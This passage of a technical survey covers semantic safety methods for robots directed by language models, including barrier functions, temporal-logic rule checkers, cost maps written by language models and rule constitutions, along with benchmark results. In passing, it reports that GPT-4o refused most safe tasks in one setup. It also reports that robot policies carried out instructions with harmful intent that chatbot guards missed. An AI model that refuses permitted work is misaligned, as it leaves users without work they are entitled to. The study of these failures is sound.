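| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 7.5% | 79.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 23.6% | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% | 10.8% | 0% | 1.6% |

GPT-4o needed the functions, because without them it refused four out of five safe tasks. But they raised the miss rate for four of the seven models, including all three newer ones in the table. The format seems to help weak models but hinder strong ones. The robot experiments still used GPT-4o because GPT-6 cost over four times as much to run.

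*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) builds a barrier function in a similar way for robots that drive around, using the live camera image. A model names regions with predicates such as "near" or "between", and each cell of the ground map gets a probability of being safe. If 30 points in a cell come from safe regions and 10 from unsafe ones, the probability is 75%. As Sosa Guzmán and colleagues point out, the hazards in this method depend on the surroundings and not on the task, so an arm would have the same forbidden regions whether it held a dry sponge or a full cup.

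### Predicates over a scene graph

A 3D scene graph is a map of labelled objects that also stores how the objects relate. *3D Scene Graphs*, a survey by Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues (2026), defines it as a set of nodes tied to points in space, with directed edges between them. Nodes have attributes such as a class, a material or a state like "closed", and edges represent relations such as "contained in" or, for a light switch and a lamp, "controls". Many graphs also have layers, with objects inside rooms and rooms inside floors.

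A safety rule can then be a combination of predicates:

$$\text{held}(x) \wedge \text{contains\_liquid}(x) \wedge \text{electronic}(y) \wedge \text{above}(x, y)$$

The robot breaks the rule if any pair of objects meets all four conditions. The rule covers soup over a tablet as well as water over a laptop, without a new query for each pair, as long as the objects' attributes are filled in.

*Task and Motion Planning in Hierarchical 3D Scene Graphs* (Ray, Bradley and colleagues, 2024) treats each fact as either true or false. The planner derives facts about types, positions and connections from the graph, and a user can add others, such as whether an object is safe or suspicious. In one test, Spot, a four-legged robot that can carry an arm, moved one object and inspected another under the condition that it never visit place 1153. To save computation, the top-level planner treats a journey as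 one jump from start to finish, so it can't detect whether the route crosses the forbidden place. It therefore has to pass the condition down to the level that picks the route. A rule that a cup must not be above the laptop poses the same problem, because a plan can satisfy it at the start and end of a movement and break it in between.

A true-or-false predicate is enough for counting violations against a budget, but it gives no warning before a violation and doesn't indicate which direction would help. Graded predicates do both. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FORGE-Tree*, scored "A is on top of B" with a penalty that is essentially

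$$\phi = \max(0,\, d - \delta)^2 + \max(0,\, h_{\min} - \Delta z)^2$$

where $d$ is the horizontal distance between the objects, $\delta$ the distance allowed, $\Delta z$ the height of A above B and $h_{\min}$ the height required. The printed formula has $d$ and $\delta$ the other way round, which would penalise A for sitting squarely on B and is presumably a slip. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, then converts the penalty into a satisfaction score. The score should run from 0 to 1, but the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so as written even a perfect placement gets only 0.5.

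An avoidance rule needs the reversed term. With $\delta = 0.2$ m, the cost $\max(0, \delta - d)^2$ is 0.01 when the cup is 0.1 m from the laptop's centre and 0.0001 at 0.19 m, so each small movement outward lowers it. Huang and colleagues used their penalties to nudge a policy's planned motion towards completing its task, and described them as soft guidance. The barrier function $h$ is also a graded predicate, but the filter treats its zero level as a hard limit.

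### Rules about order

"After touching water, do not touch the lamp" defeats any predicate that looks at a single moment. Linear temporal logic (LTL) handles such rules by adding operators for time to ordinary predicates, including $\mathbf{G}$ for "always", $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually" and $\mathbf{U}$ for "until". The lamp rule becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\text{touches(water)} \Rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{touches(lamp)}\bigr)$$

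Software can compile this formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between states as events occur. Here it needs three states: "dry", "wet" and "violated". Touching the water moves it from "dry" to "wet", and touching the lamp moves it to "violated" only if it is already in "wet". The automaton can therefore distinguish the two lamp contacts that looked identical in the camera images, and it doesn't penalize a robot that only washes cups for touching water. It also keeps its state for as long as the program runs, whereas the learned trajectory models worked with at most 200 steps.

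*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), by a different group from the one behind HazardWorld, applied this to robots directed by a language model. GPT-4 translated English rules into LTL. For example, "Never put book in mailbox" became `G !is_in(book, mail_box)`. An automaton then checked each action that the robot's own language model proposed. If the action would break a rule, the system blocked it, explained why and asked for another.

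The tests covered 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. One set was about the order of visiting rooms, and the other was about handling objects. The next table shows the share of runs that broke no rule.

| Method | Room order | Object handling |
|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 38% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 56% | 56% |
| Safety chip, unchecked translation | 84% | 94% |
| Safety chip, translation checked by experts | 100% | 100% |

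Mistranslated rules also made the robot less useful. Task success on room order was 76% with unchecked formulas and 98% with checked ones. On a real Spot robot with up to ten rules, the safety chip again reached 100%, compared with 34% when the rules were in the prompt. With more than five rules, the prompted model never completed a run without breaking a rule. Newer models would surely follow prompted rules better than this version of GPT-4 did.

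The 100% depends on the assumption that the system has correct facts about the scene, which matters more than the choice of model. Yang and colleagues took the truth of each predicate from the simulator or, on the real robot, from a prepared record of object states. An automaton can't miss a violation if the formulas, the facts and the predicted effects of each action are all correct. The experiment therefore tested translation and replanning, but not perception.

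Later benchmarks apply temporal rules to the arm's actual motion. *SafeManip* (2026) tests seven robot policies against rules in eight safety categories, written in a version of LTL for finite recordings. It divides the number of violations by the number of times the rule applied. A policy that tilts the cup in 5 of 10 carries therefore scores worse than one that tilts it in 8 of 100, even though the second has more violations. Such rules are still uncommon. *MANIGUARD* (2026) observes that recent safety tests built on the LIBERO task collection mostly check one state at a time.

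### Successful but unsafe

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces true-or-false predicates with measured quantities, which gives each rule a margin called its robustness. For the rule "while carrying the object, always keep its tilt under 15°", the robustness is the smallest value of 15° minus the tilt during the carry. If the tilt peaks at 21°, the robustness is −6°, and a negative value means the rule was violated.

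*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used STL to re-examine policies on two standard sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO (tabletop) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen). The benchmark is separate from SafeVLA, the training method. Its rules limit contact forces to 200 N, movement of bystander objects to 5 mm, tilt during transport to 15°, downward slip in the grasp to 2 cm and joint torque to 87 N·m. They also forbid the arm to hit itself. The tasks were unchanged, unlike in LIBERO-Safety, which generates new ones and makes safety part of success.

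Fifteen of the 18 LIBERO policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs, but 18–28% of their runs broke a rule. On RoboCasa-365, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful runs were unsafe, and more successful policies weren't safer. Among five that the team tested together, success ranged from 43% to 82%, while the share of safe runs stayed between 49% and 52%. The most successful of the five, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, succeeded unsafely in 37.7% of all its runs.

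To compare violations measured in newtons with those measured in degrees, Fan and colleagues scaled each one from 0 at the limit to 1 at a "severe" level, usually twice the limit. A contact of 201 N scores 0.005 and one of 500 N scores 1, whereas a true-or-false rule would treat them the same. The 21° tilt scores 6/15 = 0.4.

The size of the problem depends heavily on the limits. This table shows the average share of successful runs that were unsafe.

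| Limits | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force limit 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Force limit 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| All limits relaxed | 2.4% | 19.0% |

Force violations are the most common, but force is also the least reliable measurement. The typical force violation on LIBERO lasted a single control step of 50 ms, and simulated contact forces depend partly on the physics engine. On one kitchen task, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, which suggests that the task or the limit is at fault. The exact rates therefore deserve little weight, but successful runs contained violations at every setting. In a small trial on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

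These scores can also make a policy safer. The team paired safe and unsafe successful runs that started from the same position, and trained one policy to prefer the safe ones. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

Most of these rules are based on physical quantities. Deciding which rules apply is the semantic part, and people do it in advance with tags. The tilt rule doesn't apply to a wine bottle that has to go into a rack, because inserting it takes a tilt of about 60°. It doesn't apply to an empty bowl either, because the bowl is tagged "non-spillable". In a home, the robot would have to work out for itself which rules apply.

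### Where the map fails

An object with the wrong label gets the wrong rules. The filter for the cup and laptop picks the closest of 200 names even when none fits. If it labelled a tablet "tray", the language model would probably not produce a rule to keep water away from it, and no later step would catch the mistake. An object that the camera misses is worse, because it has neither a name nor a region, and these systems treat space as allowed unless something on the map forbids it.

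Relations are harder to get right than objects. *VeriGraph* (Ekpo, Levy and colleagues, 2024) asked vision-language models to produce scene graphs with two relations, "in" and "on", for scenes of three to seven objects. The models received the list of possible object names in advance. On a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, GPT-4V scored 0.98 for objects and 0.87 for relations in kitchen scenes, but only 65% of its graphs were correct in every detail. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure was 4%. Both models are old, and current ones would very likely do better.

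The system used the graphs to check plans, for instance by confirming that nothing was on a plate before moving it. Most failures came from errors in the graphs, and nearly every plan succeeded when the graphs were correct. On tasks given in words, checking lowered the success rate from 73% to 65%. Ekpo and colleagues attribute this drop partly to wrong graphs, and note that checking can't repair structural errors in the graph it relies on.

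Larger maps introduce further errors. Rotondi and colleagues describe how chaining separate perception modules produces duplicated, fragmented or missing nodes, and how these errors carry over into the edges. Most systems also keep only a single best guess about the state of the world. A filter that receives only a laptop's label and position can't leave a wider margin when the guess is poor.

Some facts aren't visible. A closed metal bottle looks the same full or empty, and so does an opaque cup seen from the side. In the remote-control experiment, the language model received the words "cup of water", so it didn't have to determine whether the cup held water. Rotondi and colleagues suggest using memory. If the robot filled the bottle earlier, the graph can store the state "full", and the policy can then avoid tilting it. That works for changes the robot made or saw. If somebody drinks the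 water while the robot isn't watching, it will carry the empty bottle with unnecessary care, and if somebody refills an empty one, it may tilt a full bottle over the laptop.

Positions go out of date in the same way. Brunke and colleagues scanned scenes in which only the robot moved anything, and Sosa Guzmán and colleagues build their risk field from a single image taken at the start. Suppose someone slides the laptop 0.3 m to the side after the scan. When the cup is directly above the laptop's new position, it is 0.3 m from the old centre, so the filter computes $h = 1.25$ and treats the cup's position as safe.

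## Cost functions and avoidance maps written by language models

In the semantic safety filter for the cup of water, the language model chose from 12 relations that people had already turned into geometry. A language model can also write the cost code. Users can then state rules that nobody planned for, such as "pass the vase slowly and on the left", but any bug in the model's code becomes an error in the safety rule.

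### Attraction and avoidance on a grid

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *VoxPoser*, had GPT-4 write a short Python program for each step of a task. For "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase", the program does the following:

1. It calls a detector that finds the drawer handle and the vase in the camera images and returns their 3D positions.
2. It creates two grids over the workspace, each with 100 × 100 × 100 cells and a 0 in every cell.
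3. It writes high values near the handle in the attraction grid, and high values around the vase in the avoidance grid.
4. It passes both grids to a motion planner.

After scaling both grids, the planner sets each cell's cost to essentially the avoidance value minus twice the attraction value. It searches for a low-cost path for the gripper, takes the first step and plans again, five times a second. GPT-4 writes the program once, but the program can run again on new images, so the avoidance region moves if someone moves the vase.

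A smaller, invented grid shows how the numbers in such a program determine the path. Each cell is 10 cm wide, and the vase stands beside the direct line from start (S) to target (T). For "stay away from the vase", the program writes a 1 in every cell within 20 cm of the vase's centre.

| Distance from the vase's row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
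| 20 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm | S | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | T |
| 0 cm | 0 | 1 | 1 | vase | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the gripper can't move diagonally, and a route costs 1 per move plus a weight $w$ for each marked cell it enters. The direct route takes 6 moves and enters three marked cells, so it costs $6 + 3w$. Passing the vase at 20 cm costs $8 + w$, and passing it at 30 cm costs 10. With a radius of 10 cm, the direct route would enter only one marked cell and the other two routes none. The next table shows how far from the vase the lowest-cost route passes.

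| Radius | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 1.5$ | $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| 20 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm |

At the lowest weight, doubling the radius changes nothing. At $w = 1.5$ and a radius of 20 cm, the best route still enters one marked cell, because going around it would add two moves to avoid a penalty of only 1.5. The route therefore breaks the rule even though the rule and the map are both correct.

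VoxPoser fixes the weights at 2 for attraction and 1 for avoidance. If the scaling sets the highest value in each grid to 1, GPT-4 can't make a lone vase matter more by writing 100 instead of 1. It can then only widen the radius or rate one object higher than another.

A real arm told to move above one object while staying away from another succeeded in 9 of 10 runs, and in 8 of 10 when people disturbed the scene. A language model that chose from ready-made movements never succeeded. In simulation, keeping a stated number of centimetres from an object worked in 85–90% of runs, but pushing a block while staying away from an obstacle worked in only 45–55%. Huang and colleagues traced most of the errors on the real robot to perception. The planner also considered only the gripper's path, so the arm's elbow could still hit an object that the gripper avoided.

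### Grading contact instead of forbidding it

In a crowded cupboard, a rule against touching anything may leave the robot with no path. A person reaching for a jar would brush against a curtain but not a wine glass. *IMPACT* (Ling, Owalekar et al., 2025) builds this distinction into the map. GPT-4o receives an image with numbered objects and rates each from 0 to 10, with higher scores for objects that tolerate contact less, so users don't have to say what to avoid. In one scene it gave a toy bear 3 and a wine glass 8.

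The planner may push objects rated 5 or lower and treats the rest as obstacles. A one-point change in GPT-4o's rating can therefore open or close a route. The ratings also don't include force limits, so the bear's rating of 3 allows the arm to push it without specifying how hard.

Pushing the bear is safe only if it doesn't slide into the glass. For each point on the edge of a pushable object, the software samples pushes with slightly different angles and distances and scores where the object would end up. A clear outcome scores 1, contact with another pushable object 0.6, contact with a fragile object 0.1 and contact with the target 0.025. The weighted average $f$ of these scores then changes the map value from the object's own rating $M$ to

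$$M' = \alpha M + (1 - \alpha)(10 - 10f)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, an invented value, $M'$ is 1.5 for pushing the bear into free space and $1.5 + 4.5 = 6$ for pushing it into the glass. The A* search algorithm then plans a sequence of moves, rotations and pushes, tracking where each push would leave the object. In one scene, its plan turned the gripper and pushed a stack of books at a total cost of 23.5, because the route without pushing cost 50.

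Across 20 simulated scenes, the versions of this planner had the following success rates.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No pushing | 15.75% |
| Pushing allowed, every object rated 0 | 65.00% |
| GPT-4o's ratings, push direction ignored | 57.50% |
| GPT-4o's ratings and push direction (IMPACT) | 73.75% |

Most of the gain came from allowing contact at all, and GPT-4o's ratings added about nine points. That figure may overstate the ratings' benefit, because the planner was minimising the same ratings that partly defined success. A run succeeded only if it reached the target, moved no object 10 cm or more that a person had marked as fragile, and kept the total rating of everything it touched below 10.

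On a real arm, IMPACT succeeded in 61% of runs. LAPP, an earlier method that takes sentences such as "can collide with toys", succeeded in 49% with objects it had been trained on and 40% with new ones. In a user study, 25 participants compared videos without knowing which method produced them, and they also preferred IMPACT in more of the real scenes. Some failures came from ratings that people would disagree with. In others, the arm got stuck on an obstacle and couldn't recover because it followed its plan without observing the scene again.

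### Filling in a template

A language model has less room for error if it fills in a form instead of writing a program. In *From Words to Safety*, GPT-4o turns an instruction to a wheeled robot into a record with five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, and limits on forward and turning speed. "Keep 0.25 m away from cars" might become `{"type": "exclusion", "obj": "car", "buffer": 0.25}`. A person can read the record and correct it before the robot moves.

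To find the cars, the software runs two image models. One can look for any named object but outlines it roughly, while the other draws precise outlines without matching them to the user's words. The software keeps the precise outlines that overlap enough with the rough ones and uses depth readings to place them in 3D. It accumulates them as the robot moves and projects them onto a floor map.

Each record then gives a margin $l(x)$, which is positive when the robot is safe. For an exclusion zone, the margin is the distance to the object minus the buffer. For a speed rule, it is the speed limit minus the current speed. For an instruction such as "be extra careful near stairs", it is the larger of the distance and speed margins, so the robot may be near the stairs or moving fast, but not both.

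The filter predicts the next few moments for many possible command sequences and scores each by its worst margin. The best available score is

$$V = \max_{u_0, \dots, u_{H-1}} \; \min_{k} \; l(x_k)$$

where $u_0$ to $u_{H-1}$ are the commands and $x_k$ is the predicted state at step $k$. Suppose the planned motion has margins of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Its score is 0.1, below the threshold of 0.25, so the filter replaces it with the safest sequence it has found, perhaps braking, with margins of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The search samples only 50 sequences at a time and looks only a short way ahead, so it offers no formal guarantee. It works well in practice largely because a wheeled robot can stop. An arm carrying a full cup has no equally safe default, since stopping abruptly can spill the water.

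GPT-4o produced a correct record in 52 of 60 attempts and returned a clarification request in the other eight. The system then ran in simulated homes and gardens, with five runs per rule.

| Type of rule | Obeyed, geometric filter only | Obeyed, full system | Obeyed and reached the goal, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't go beneath something | 80% | 100% | 92% |
| Keep a set distance | 0% | 100% | 80% |
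| Slow down near something | 17% | 93% | 90% |
| Two rules combined | 33% | 93% | 73% |
| Vague warnings | 0% | 100% | 60% |

Nearly all the failed runs timed out because the forbidden region was too large or the filter kept overriding the route. The last row covers only two warnings, or ten runs. The simulator also supplied noise-free sensor data. The route planner knew about the forbidden regions, so the results are not due to the filter alone. In a cluttered office, a small real robot obeyed "Don't go under the standing desk" despite noisy depth readings.

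### Naming one hazard: the AEGIS layer

*VLSA* gives language an even smaller role. Its safety layer, AEGIS, sits between a vision-language-action model and the arm. Before the arm moves, a vision-language model receives the instruction and an image and names the one obstacle most likely to get in the way, for example "Red milk carton". A detector finds the carton, and two depth cameras supply its 3D points. The software computes the smallest ellipsoid that contains these points. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, surrounds the gripper.

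The barrier function $h$ is the gap between the two ellipsoids. To compute it, the software places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid, measures the distance from the plane to the obstacle, and turns the plane until that distance is as large as possible. As in the semantic safety filter, a quadratic program corrects the policy's command, this time to satisfy $\dot{h} \ge -10h$. At a gap of 5 cm, this constraint permits an approach at up to 50 cm/s. The correction takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

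A theorem guarantees that the gripper won't hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right object and each ellipsoid fully encloses its contents. The second condition may fail because the software removes stray points by discarding the 20% farthest from the centre of the cloud. On a tall bottle, those are likely to include points on the neck and the base.

The same team built SafeLIBERO to test the layer. It adds obstacles to 16 simulated tabletop tasks, either next to the target object or in the arm's path. Over 1,600 runs, AEGIS raised the share without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked obstacles into the objects it needed. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The filter can push the arm into positions absent from the policy's training data, such as unusually high above the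 table, and the policy may not recover.

The team blamed the remaining collisions on perception and on parts of the arm outside the gripper's ellipsoid. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) reran AEGIS with the correct obstacle supplied by the simulator, so it couldn't pick the wrong one. They compared it with their own filter, which maps all occupied space and protects the whole arm and the object it is holding. They also counted collisions differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

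| Filter | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Whole arm, held object ignored | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| Whole arm and held object | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

AEGIS still collided in 27% of runs, so better hazard naming alone would not have been enough to prevent collisions. Including the held object made the largest difference to the whole-arm filter. That filter had a third as many collisions as AEGIS but completed fewer tasks, so the share of runs that were both safe and successful was about the same for both.

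Helping the arm return to its task has had less effect so far. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, added waypoints that lead the gripper around the obstacle and back to its original path. Safe successes rose from 47.2% to 49.7%, a difference of about eight runs out of 320, which could easily be chance.

Naming the hazard only once, at the start, fails when objects move. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports another SafeLIBERO test, in which obstacles slid into the arm's path. With a fixed-ellipsoid filter modelled on AEGIS, the arm collided in about 71% of runs. With the paper's own filter, which tracked every object and used the policy's internal attention to identify the one the arm was reaching for, it collided in about 27%.

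These filters all prevent collisions, but none represents what an object is for. AEGIS would not stop a robot from holding a cup of water well above a laptop, and SafeLIBERO would count the run as safe because it records only collisions. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) also tests semantic rules, and found that more varied training data made policies safer, though they still misinterpreted some of these rules.

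### Faults that raise no error

Crashes in generated robot code are easy to notice because the robot stops. *Forgetful Large Language Models* (2023) points out that other errors surface only when the outcome is bad. *Creating and Repairing Robot Programs in Open-World Domains* (2024) describes a system that rewrites a failed program only after the software or a user reports an error, so a wrong cost function that runs without a reported error does not trigger a repair.

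*RoboInspector* (Ying, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how often generated code works in VoxPoser's framework. For putting rubbish in a bin, average success across eight models was 50% with a bare instruction and 69% when the instruction also gave the purpose and the limits of the workspace. With the detailed instruction, GPT-3.5 reached 40% and DeepSeek-V3 90%. Today's models write far better code, so nonsense programs should now be rare. But these figures measure task success, not avoidance, and a model that codes well can still write a cost function that fails silently when the detector fails.

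One easy test is to put a vase at a known position and read the cost at a few points before the robot moves. The next table shows what several versions of the 20 cm rule would return.

| Generated cost | At the vase | 15 cm away | At its mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Radius entered in metres | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left and right swapped | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vase not detected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
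| Weight too low | 1 | 1 | 0 |

**Units and frames.** VoxPoser's function for marking a region takes distances in centimetres, so a program that passes 0.2, meaning metres, protects only 2 mm around the vase's centre. A range check that rejects any radius under a centimetre would catch this. Code that mixes the camera's coordinates with the robot's can swap directions, and checking the cost at known points reveals the error. Programs sometimes also compare the wrong quantities. In *EMOS* (2024), a system for teams of robots, some generated code checked whether an object was within an arm's reach by comparing only the difference in height. For an arm with a reach of 0.8 m, an object 1.2 m away and 0.3 m higher would pass that check. People also mix up units. The formula in *From Words to Safety*, as printed, subtracts the buffer, in metres, from speed margins in metres per second.

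**Missing objects.** VoxPoser's avoidance grid starts at zero everywhere. If the detector finds no vase and the program loops over an empty list, the grid stays at zero and the planner takes the direct route. A program that asked for the first item in the list would crash, which is safer. *RoboScript* (2024) reports a similar error, in which generated code took a bounding box of zeros to mean that a plate was empty. The remedy is to treat "not found" as unknown and have the robot stop or ask whenever a rule names an object the detector can't find.

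A simulator can catch part of this earlier. *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (2023) ran generated programs against a list of the objects and places that existed. Invented objects and places caused between 34% and 81% of the execution errors, depending on the model. This kind of test catches a rule about a vase that doesn't exist, but it doesn't catch the camera's failure to detect a real one.

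**Weights that are too low.** The last row of the table is identical to the first because the map is correct and the fault is in how the planner uses it. Running the planner is the only way to find this fault, ideally in a scene where the shortest route breaks the rule. In the example grid with a 20 cm radius, any weight above 2 makes the planner choose the clear route. The same weight may fail in a room where the clear route is much longer. A hard constraint like the one in AEGIS can't be outweighed, but it can leave the robot with no permitted movement.

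Limiting what the language model may write prevents some of these faults. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a system that maps each call it accepts to a template people wrote in advance. A separate layer plans the motion and checks its geometry. A fixed template can set the units and coordinates once for all rules, but it can't ensure that the model names the right object or chooses a sensible distance.

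## Vague and context-dependent wording in safety rules

People who state safety rules rarely include numbers. They say "keep the cup away from the laptop" and expect the listener to know how far. The wording of a safety rule can be unclear in four ways:

- **Degree.** "Near" and "gently" have no agreed limit.
- **Category.** A rule about liquids may or may not cover a wet sponge.
- **Context.** A robot may hold a knife by the handle, and it may tilt a full cup over a sink.
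- **Reference.** The table may have no laptop on it, or two.

A designer can respond by setting a fixed threshold, using a graded score, defaulting to caution, querying a model repeatedly, or asking the person. Each method helps with only some of these problems.

### How far "away" is

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a table between a laptop and a stack of books that are 45 cm apart. The cup is 8 cm wide and 10 cm tall, and the gripper needs 3 cm of free space next to the books. The gap between the laptop and the cup can then be at most 45 − 8 − 3 = 34 cm.

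| Required gap | Where the cup can stand | If it tips towards the laptop from the minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 5–34 cm away | The rim lands 5 cm onto the laptop |
| 15 cm | 15–34 cm away | The rim stops 5 cm short, but the water may not |
| 40 cm | Nowhere | – |

If the software takes "away" to mean 15 cm, the task is easy. If the person says "well away" and the software sets the distance to 40 cm, no permitted position exists, so the robot has to refuse, move the books or ask.

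A fixed distance threshold, such as 15 cm, is easy to check and gives the same answer every time. But it puts 14.9 cm and 15.1 cm in opposite categories, and it means little until someone decides where to measure from. On a laptop 35 cm wide, a point 15 cm to the side of the centre is still on the laptop.

A graded membership function replaces the cut-off with a slope. If everyone would call 5 cm too close and nobody would object to 40 cm, a simple choice for the distances $d$ between them is

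$$\mu(d) = \frac{40 - d}{35}$$

with 1 below that range and 0 above it. The cost is 0.71 at 15 cm and 0.17 at 34 cm, so a planner that minimises it puts the cup at 34 cm instead of giving up. The drawback appears when training adds up the cost over time. A cup that stands at 34 cm for 200 steps accumulates about 34 units, as much as a cup that spends 34 steps right beside the laptop. Under a budget of 25, training would push the policy away from the best position on the table. Someone also had to choose both ends of the slope, so this method needs two numbers where the threshold needed one.

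A cautious default is to use the strictest plausible reading, but here that is 40 cm, which makes the task impossible. The navigation robot in *From Words to Safety* had a milder version of this problem. It obeyed vague warnings but often failed to reach its goal. Slowing the arm near the laptop, as the caution levels in the semantic safety filter do, gives some protection without making any space off-limits.

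"Gently" is hard to turn into a constraint because the right force limit depends on the object. A force of 200 N, the limit Fan and colleagues applied to contact forces, would crush an egg, but a limit low enough to protect an egg might prevent the robot from opening a stiff drawer. The system therefore needs a limit for each kind of object, and must classify the object correctly to apply the right one.

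### Borderline members of a category

The semantic safety filter let the arm turn a dry sponge freely. A wet sponge could drip on a laptop, although most people wouldn't call a sponge a liquid. Changing a threshold doesn't solve this problem, because the rule applies to liquids and a wet sponge only partly fits that category.

One approach is to restate the rule in terms of the harm, for example "nothing that can drip above electronics". This covers the sponge, a wet cloth and a melting ice cube, but it makes perception harder, since a damp sponge and a dripping one can look the same to a camera. A cautious default of treating every sponge as wet is fairly unrestrictive here, because the robot only has to go around the laptop and can still wipe the table.

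Another option is to ask a model several times and take the majority answer, as Brunke and colleagues did for each spatial relation. Suppose a model answers "yes, a wet sponge counts as a liquid" 60% of the time, and its answers are independent. The majority of five answers is then "yes" about 68% of the time, and the majority of 51 answers about 93%. Voting makes the output more stable, but it also makes a weak leaning look like a firm rule. The share of "yes" answers is more informative than the majority answer alone. Each extra query also takes time, so the vote has to happen before the arm moves.

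### Settings that reverse a rule

"Never touch the knife" is a sensible rule until somebody asks the robot to put the knife away. "Keep the cup upright" is sensible until the robot has to empty the cup. In these cases the surroundings or the task reverse the verdict, so no single threshold for touch or tilt will do. A designer can write the exception into the rule:

$$\text{tilt}(\text{cup}) > 15^\circ \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{above}(\text{cup}, \text{sink})$$

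The rule against tilting the cup has an exception when the cup is over the sink, but that exception shouldn't apply if there might be a phone in the sink. The knife rule has an exception for one part of the object, so the map has to separate the handle from the blade. A cautious default that ignores these exceptions is simpler, but it prevents the robot from washing up. Querying the model repeatedly helps only if it receives the relevant context. If the sink is cropped out of the image, five queries will probably all return the same wrong answer.

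Sometimes whether an instruction is harmful depends on the reason behind it. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, kept the robot's task and the objects fixed and changed only the reason for the request. One instruction was to put cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. When the harm was only implied, human annotators recognised it in 82% of the instructions, while three text filters built for chatbots flagged between 0% and 6%. The robot policy π0.5 completed the task in more than 95% of runs, whether the stated reason was harmless or harmful. A semantic cost computed from camera images would not have helped either, because the images don't show the reason.

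A model can also know the exception and still fail to apply it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The models behaved safely almost every time in the written tests. In the simulator they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The team designed the situations to expose failures, so the rate doesn't predict how often this would happen in homes, but it shows that a written test can reveal little about whether a model will follow a rule that depends on who is in the room.

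### No laptop, or two

If the stack of books on the table were a second laptop, "the laptop" could mean either one. For a prohibition, the cautious default is to protect every match. If the cup must stay at least 15 cm from both laptops, it can stand only between 15 and 22 cm from the first one, so the strip of permitted positions shrinks from 19 cm to 7 cm. If the minimum distance is 20 cm, no permitted position remains. Protecting only the likelier laptop preserves the space but risks protecting the wrong one. If only one of the two is in use, checking the screens might settle which one is meant, with less downside than either option.

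The same default doesn't work for instructions. A robot told to put the cup beside the laptop can't obey by putting it beside both.

When the detector doesn't find an object named in a rule, the person may have been mistaken and the rule requires nothing, or the detector may have missed the object and the rule matters a great deal. Accepting the nearest match hides this difference, as when Tabbara and colleagues' filter mistook a yellow cylinder for a yellow cube. A robot told not to touch the blade in a kitchen with no visible knife can keep the rule in memory and apply it when it opens the cutlery drawer, but it has to repeat detection for as long as the rule is in force. Graded match scores are risky here because a low score may reflect a poor camera angle.

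### Rules that a model writes and amends

Nobody can list by hand all the exceptions to safety rules that a household needs. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had models write the rules. A set of these rules, which they call a constitution, goes into the prompt of a model that decides whether a proposed action is acceptable.

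A model identifies what could go wrong in an image of a real scene and writes a rule against it. Rules from many images then make up constitutions that range from a few general principles to long lists of specific instructions. In the next step, automatic amendment, a language model searches for cases that a rule handles badly and rewrites the rule to allow for them. As an invented example, "never touch a knife" might become "do not touch the blade of a knife, and hold the knife by its handle only when the task requires it".

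To test the constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark, which contains about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. Some situations came from images and others from hospital injury reports. The team used the injury reports only for test questions and drew the tested constitutions from images. This makes the test somewhat harder, because rules based on images also had to apply to the accidents in the reports.

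The headline result was 84.3% agreement with human judgments, using Gemini 1.5 Pro and averaged over an ordinary mode and an adversarial mode meant to mislead the model. In the ordinary mode, agreement was 87.7% with the same constitution and 83.6% without one. The written rules therefore removed about a quarter of the errors, but most of the agreement came from the model's general knowledge. If the two modes count equally, agreement in the adversarial mode was about 81%.

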